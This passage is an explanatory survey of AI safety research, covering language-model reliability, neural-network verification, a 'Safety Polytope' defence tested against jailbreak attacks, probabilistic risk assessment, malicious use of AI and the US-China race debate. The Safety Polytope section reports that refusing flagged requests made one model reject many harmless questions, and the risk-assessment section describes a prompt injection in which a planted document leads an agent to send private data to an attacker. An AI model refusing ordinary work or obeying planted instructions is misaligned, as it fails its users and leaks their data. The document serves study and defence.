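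Bigger models with more training on human feedback gave more correct answers, but they didn't become reliable on easy questions first, as a person would. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, so users still couldn't find a range of easy tasks where they could safely stop checking. Older models had often dodged a question or produced something that wasn't an answer, while newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. People checking the answers to hard questions frequently missed these errors.

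The 2024 team also found that newer models were less sensitive to phrasing, and later research supports this. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that, across six sizes of Qwen 3, larger models are more consistent across paraphrases, as are models that reason at length, though many answers still changed with the wording. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), newer models tended to do better, but even GPT-5, the most reliable model tested, did 18.3% worse when the prompts varied subtly.

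Models have improved less at declining to answer when they should. On the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* (2025), the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion version. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, reports that bigger models start an answer with better knowledge, but once they have made a mistake, further mistakes follow faster.

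So the 2024 title is wrong if "reliable" means correct or consistent, since the paper's own results showed improvement on both. The title is more defensible as a complaint about models that answer when they should decline, although the models in *AbstentionBench* are also old now. The point about easy questions is still open, and tests of consistency can't settle it because a model can be consistently wrong.

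### Kinds of AI and public roles

In 2020 Hernández-Orallo published "AI Paradigms and AI Safety" with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three others. It links safety problems to artefacts, the kinds of system people build, and to techniques, the methods they use to build them. The distinction is useful because problems with artefacts and problems with techniques need different remedies. Reward hacking, for example, comes from the technique of learning from rewards and can occur in a game player or a chatbot. People may trust an assistant too much because of the kind of system it is, however its developers trained it.

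According to Hernández-Orallo's website, Hernández-Orallo now works mainly as Director of Research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and is on partial leave from a professorship in Valencia. Hernández-Orallo also runs an international training program on evaluating AI and serves on the scientific panel of the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. On the panel, Hernández-Orallo, who distrusts average scores, advises regulators who have to judge models from their test results.

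### Xiaowei Huang: proving that an answer will not change

Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool is best known for work on proofs that cover every input in a region, whereas even a very good set of tests covers only the inputs somebody tried.

Suppose a network reads road signs and correctly labels one photo "stop". An engineer chooses a maximum distance from the photo, such as a 1% change in the brightness of any pixel. Verifying the network at that photo means showing that every image within that distance gets the same label. In symbols, if f is the network, x the photo and r the distance, then f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ no further than r from x. A single image that breaks this rule, called an adversarial example, disproves the claim.

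The same idea applies outside image recognition. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) describes a property that requires a robot's network not to choose the action that would hit a nearby obstacle. The paper also questions the usual practice of classifying networks as simply safe or unsafe, since some forbidden actions are only marginally dangerous and others are severely dangerous.

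Huang's work on this began with *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2017). The method systematically searches the region around an input for changes of a given type that alter the network's answer, and carries the analysis from one layer to the next. It relies on a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. The network fails if the solver finds an adversarial example, but a completed search that finds none guarantees that no change of that type within the region alters the answer.

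When only a few features could vary, the method sometimes found adversarial examples within seconds. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of features. For example, if each pixel can stay the same, get slightly lighter or get slightly darker, ten pixels allow 59,049 combinations and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Even a thumbnail of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but Huang and colleagues still called the computation "prohibitive" for larger images. Each proof also covers only one input, so the engineer has to start again with the next photo.

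Huang and various co-authors then looked for evidence that was easier to obtain. By 2018 they were publishing approximate methods with guarantees, and ways of testing a network without looking inside it. At SAFECOMP in 2020 and 2021, Huang, Xingyu Zhao and others presented a safety framework for critical systems that contain neural networks, and a way of assessing reliability that combines robustness checks with testing under realistic use. This moved the work closer to what an assurance case needs, since evidence from realistic use at least addresses the York engineers' doubts about proofs over tiny pixel changes.

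The original question is harder to define for language models. A tiny change in brightness doesn't change what a picture of a stop sign shows, but changing "is" to "isn't" reverses a sentence's meaning, while rewriting every word may preserve it. To prove that a model gives the same answer to all nearby questions, a verifier would need a definition of "nearby" based on meaning. Researchers mostly test a sample of paraphrases instead, as in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Such tests can show that a model is inconsistent but can't prove that it will always be consistent.

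### Xin Cynthia Chen: learning where the unsafe region begins

Distance is easier to define inside a language model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers called activations. Xin Cynthia Chen's main result on language models uses this. Chen studied at the University of Hong Kong, interned at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and then began a PhD at ETH Zurich under Andreas Krause. The PhD is on safe reinforcement learning, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Xin Cynthia Chen* page. Researchers in that field often train a system to pursue a reward while keeping certain penalties below a limit, and *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies this idea to text.

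They start with examples labeled only as safe or unsafe and record the model's activations for each. From these they learn a set of flat boundaries that enclose the safe examples. The enclosed region is a polytope, which is like a polygon but in thousands of dimensions, so they call the method SaP, for Safety Polytope. Each boundary requires a weighted sum of features to stay below a threshold. A small extra layer, also learned, produces these features and helps separate ideas that the model's raw activations mix together.

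The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Before the model produces each word, the method checks whether the activations lie inside the region. If they don't, it looks for the smallest change that brings them back in, and the model continues from there. In a made-up example with two numbers and no extra layer, the rule is that 2a + b must not exceed 4. The point a = 2, b = 1 gives 5, so it is outside. Lowering a to 1.5 is the smallest correction that works.

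Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine methods of tricking a model into giving harmful answers. They reserved one method for evaluation and trained SaP on examples from the three most effective of the other eight. The table shows the average success rate of the attacks.

| Model | Without SaP | With SaP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

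Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed. But refusing every request that the polytope classed as unsafe cut Ministral's score from 63.4% to 28.5%, presumably because the model also refused many harmless questions. An ordinary neural classifier of the same size was better than the polytope at telling safe from unsafe text, yet it gave weaker protection when the researchers used it to steer the model. A safeguard's accuracy as a detector may therefore be a poor guide to how well it protects a model.

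Some of the boundaries also came to correspond to recognizable kinds of harm, although the training labels didn't specify any. One responded mostly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. An engineer could in principle see which boundary a reply had crossed, which most safeguards don't allow. Many other boundaries rarely responded to anything.

Under many attacks the steered models, especially Ministral, produced incoherent text, a drawback of the protection that the exam scores don't measure. Incoherent text lowers the attack rate because it is useless to an attacker, but a developer would want a clear refusal. The three models were also small even for 2025, so the figures may not hold for a frontier system.

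SaP also doesn't provide the kind of proof Huang looked for. It learns its boundaries from examples, and Chen and colleagues say the existing theory on learning such shapes rests on assumptions that are hard to check in practice. A harmful reply can fall inside the learned region if the training examples contained nothing like it.

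## AI risk and governance: Richard Mallah and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh

Richard Mallah works on unprecedented dangers. Mallah founded and leads the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a nonprofit think tank that works on risk assessment, policy and technical safety. Before that, Mallah headed risk management systems at the asset manager BlackRock during the financial crisis and co-led a group on AI auditing at the consultancy Keystone Strategy.

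Mallah joined the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and still works there part-time as its principal AI safety strategist. For the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, Mallah led work on *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a forerunner of the workshop organizers' AI Safety Landscape. It maps technical problems in the field, which helps researchers choose projects. Mallah's later research is about judging how dangerous a particular model is, which developers can't do with the map.

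### Searching for hazards

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), with Mallah as last author, applies an established engineering method to AI systems. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) traces the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. It became prominent during the Apollo space program, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance that a chain of failures will damage a reactor core. The method needs adapting because engineers can divide a nuclear plant into parts whose failure rates they know, but nobody can divide a neural network that way. An AI system may also find ways to reach its goal that its designers didn't foresee.

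Assessors start from a tree of categories instead of a list of well-known dangers. Its four main branches cover what the system can do, what it knows about risky subjects, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. These branches divide into "aspects", such as planning ability or knowledge of biochemistry, and then into example hazards. Assessors add their own hazards to these examples.

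Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed and ask what new harm becomes possible. They look for harm from both competence and incompetence. A system that reasons well might invent a new scam, while one that misunderstands cause and effect might make disastrous decisions when running a power plant. The worst cases may combine the two, as when a system plans very well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan. In deeper assessments, they also consider aspects in pairs.

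All this takes time, so Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their related complaint about safety cases is that an assessor who needs a manageable argument may define the context too narrowly and leave out the real dangers.

### From an ability to a harm

Next, assessors connect an ability to a harm through a chain of causes. They can work forward from the ability or backward from the harm, and doing both helps them find missing links. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent answers questions using a collection of documents. An attacker adds a document with hidden instructions. The agent later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker.

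Harm can also grow as it spreads. If many hospitals adopt the same diagnostic model, a small bias in it can disadvantage the same group of patients at all of them. Wisakanto and colleagues catalogue the ways harm spreads, which they call propagation operators, so that assessors also consider harm beyond the first people affected.

Assessors then estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these chances together. The following path and its numbers are invented and cover one year.

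| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can find and exploit flaws in power-grid software | 50% | 50% |
| Criminals get past its safeguards and use it for this | 10% | 5% |
| Their attack reaches the grid's controls | 5% | 0.25% |
| The blackout kills at least 20 people | 20% | 0.05% |

The result is 1 in 2,000. The method replaces that figure with a band, here likelihood level 5, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, because the exact figure would look more precise than it is. Severity has six levels. Level 2 starts at 20 deaths or $200 million in damage, level 3 at 700 deaths, and level 6 at 500 million deaths. A standard table converts likelihood level 5 and severity level 2 into a risk level of 3, on a scale from 0 to 9.

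Assessors can give one path several outcomes. Suppose an attack on the grid's controls also has a 2% chance of killing at least 700 people. That outcome has a probability of 1 in 20,000. It is one likelihood level lower and one severity level higher, so its risk level is again 3.

The table doesn't seem to exaggerate remote catastrophes. It gives risk level 7 both to a disaster with at least 700 deaths and a 1 in 10 chance and to one with 500 million deaths and a 1 in a million chance. At those minimums, the expected number of deaths is 70 in the first case and 500 in the second.

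For every path, assessors record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. If a red team (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence for the step about safeguards. Team members make their estimates separately, then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely. They don't have to agree, and the team uses the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

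The final report card also shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects instead of an average, so that minor risks don't hide a serious one. But a team that thinks of more scenarios has more chances to find a high-risk one, so a thorough assessment may make a model look worse than a hasty one would. Comparisons between models are fair only if the teams put in similar effort.

The method is still new. According to PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the team released an alpha version of a spreadsheet for assessors in November 2024. The 2025 paper reports favorable comments from risk experts, who also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start.

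### How much the numbers can bear

Multiplying the chances of the separate steps doesn't make up for a lack of good evidence about them. Errors in the same direction also compound. In the invented example, tripling each of the last three chances raises the combined chance from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 74, and the risk level from 3 to 5.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that probability alone is a poor tool for such questions. Lohn's subject is p(doom), experts' estimates of the chance of an AI apocalypse. The main text doesn't discuss Mallah's method, but much of the argument applies to that method too.

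Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a "Belief" of 1/6 that you will roll one. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance. Estimating the probability at 1/3, based only on the sides you have seen, leaves out that information.

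Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against an AI catastrophe, and treating whatever is left over as ignorance. In one study, a group of skeptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%. The skeptics would then see substantial evidence against catastrophe (about 50%), while the worried group would see almost none (0.15%) and regard nearly everything as unknown. These figures are only one possibility, since nobody asked the experts the extra question. If the figures were right, the two groups should be arguing about the case against catastrophe.

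The brief acknowledges that Lohn's tools also have problems. Experts would still be assigning numbers to things they don't know, and they have had less practice with Belief than with probability. The rules for combining opinions can also produce very different results. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is instead certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2%.

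Even so, Lohn has identified a real weakness in a single risk level. The 5% in the invented example could mean that experts had attacked many grids and seldom got in, or that nobody had ever tried. Mallah's group requires assessors to write down which it is and wants people to read those notes with the report card, but a busy executive may read only the card.

Wisakanto and colleagues concede much of this. They expect their estimates for unprecedented events to be imprecise and not perfectly reproducible, and they say that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously degrade the results. They answer that decision-makers will act on some view of the risk anyway, and that broad bands with written reasons are better than unexamined intuition. Waiting for evidence is also dangerous if the first clear evidence would be a disaster. When the possible harm is enormous, even a rough estimate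 well below 1% can justify precautions.

This is a good defense of the method as a way to find dangers and decide which to work on first. It is a weaker defense of another use the paper proposes, where a risk level could trigger a halt to deployment, because a developer that wanted to release a model would only have to argue for slightly lower numbers at a few steps.

Mallah has since co-authored *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (February 2026), which treats the main difficulty as unsolved. The paper describes risk modeling for frontier AI as nascent and warns that scores can create a false sense of precision. One of its open questions is how to make risk models comprehensive with so little historical data, especially on loss of control. The paper has 29 authors, and a note says they don't all necessarily endorse every part.

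### Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the malicious use of AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge center that sponsored the first AISafety workshop. Its researchers study dangers that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilization. He has also worked on measurement, and Hernández-Orallo lists joint papers with him on the generality of natural and artificial intelligence (2021) and on how useful and safe language models are when ordinary people use them (2022).

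In February 2018, Ó hÉigeartaigh also published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 23 others. They looked about five years ahead and expected attacks to become cheaper and more common as AI took over work that had required skilled people. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as swarms of drones too large for people to control, and thought attacks would be better targeted and harder to trace.

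Their forecasts about computer crime have held up best. *Open Problems* counts sophisticated cyberattacks among the risks of current frontier AI. It gives the example of moderately skilled criminals using AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages, all of which would have fitted into the 2018 report. In August 2025 Anthropic reported a real case, in which a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them.

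The 2018 group was also right that people would use faked voices and videos in politics. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. It is much less clear that such fakes have changed an election result. The forecasts of physical attacks are harder to judge. In one scenario, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot that recognizes a finance minister's face. Drones have since become common weapons, but armies are their main users.

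The report dealt mostly with tools built for a single job, such as imitating a voice or writing phishing messages. It came out a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and by 2026 one general-purpose model could help with most stages of a cyberattack. Misuse of such a model is harder to prevent because people also use it for a great deal of legitimate work.

### The 2023 letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to his website, Hernández-Orallo signed both and gave many interviews as a result. Mallah worked for the Future of Life Institute, but that doesn't establish that he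 signed its letter.

The leading laboratories didn't pause. One common objection to the letter was that China would catch up if American companies slowed down.

### Is there a race with China?

Ó hÉigeartaigh had been writing about this kind of objection for years. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), written with the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave, jointly won the best paper award at that year's AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished talk of a race from an actual race and examined the risks of each, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. They saw some basis for the talk, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

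In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh took a harder line. The "fiction" is that the United States and China are racing toward an AI so powerful that the winner would gain a decisive and lasting advantage. He thinks this story is dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lays out much of the evidence. The 2026 article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, one other person and Transformer's editor, so it isn't independent support. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI. China's top planning body has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.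 The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

The article also describes who benefits from the story. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would let China take the lead. This history is a reason to check the claim, but a self-interested argument can still be correct.

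The evidence about China is stronger, but it has gaps. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan China released in March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring ways to develop it. Low spending is also ambiguous, because Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips, partly due to American export controls, and might spend little even if they badly wanted to win.

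People who believe in the race also reply that China's present plans may not last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use and now heads Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thought the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 showed that the race was very competitive. But Sacks defines winning differently, as the world using American technology instead of Chinese. That kind of competition plainly exists, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument doesn't refute it.

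Other critics think racing would be a mistake whatever China intends. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that the companies say they are racing and behave as if they were, but argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, likewise maintain that the race with China isn't worth running. News of a Chinese AGI program would be a weaker reply to this argument, because it wouldn't make an uncontrollable system any safer to build.

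The historian Niall Ferguson accepts that the United States and China are in an AI race. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that he also sees a race between companies, and believes the race with China largely explains why Washington hasn't regulated the companies. He therefore thinks an agreement with China would have to come before real control of the companies, a conclusion Ó hÉigeartaigh might welcome. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the United States has more freedom to regulate on its own than Ferguson supposes, provided its politicians stop believing that there is a race with China.

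There is some evidence, though only from one person's account, that the story affects China as well. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. In 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with the US side led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.
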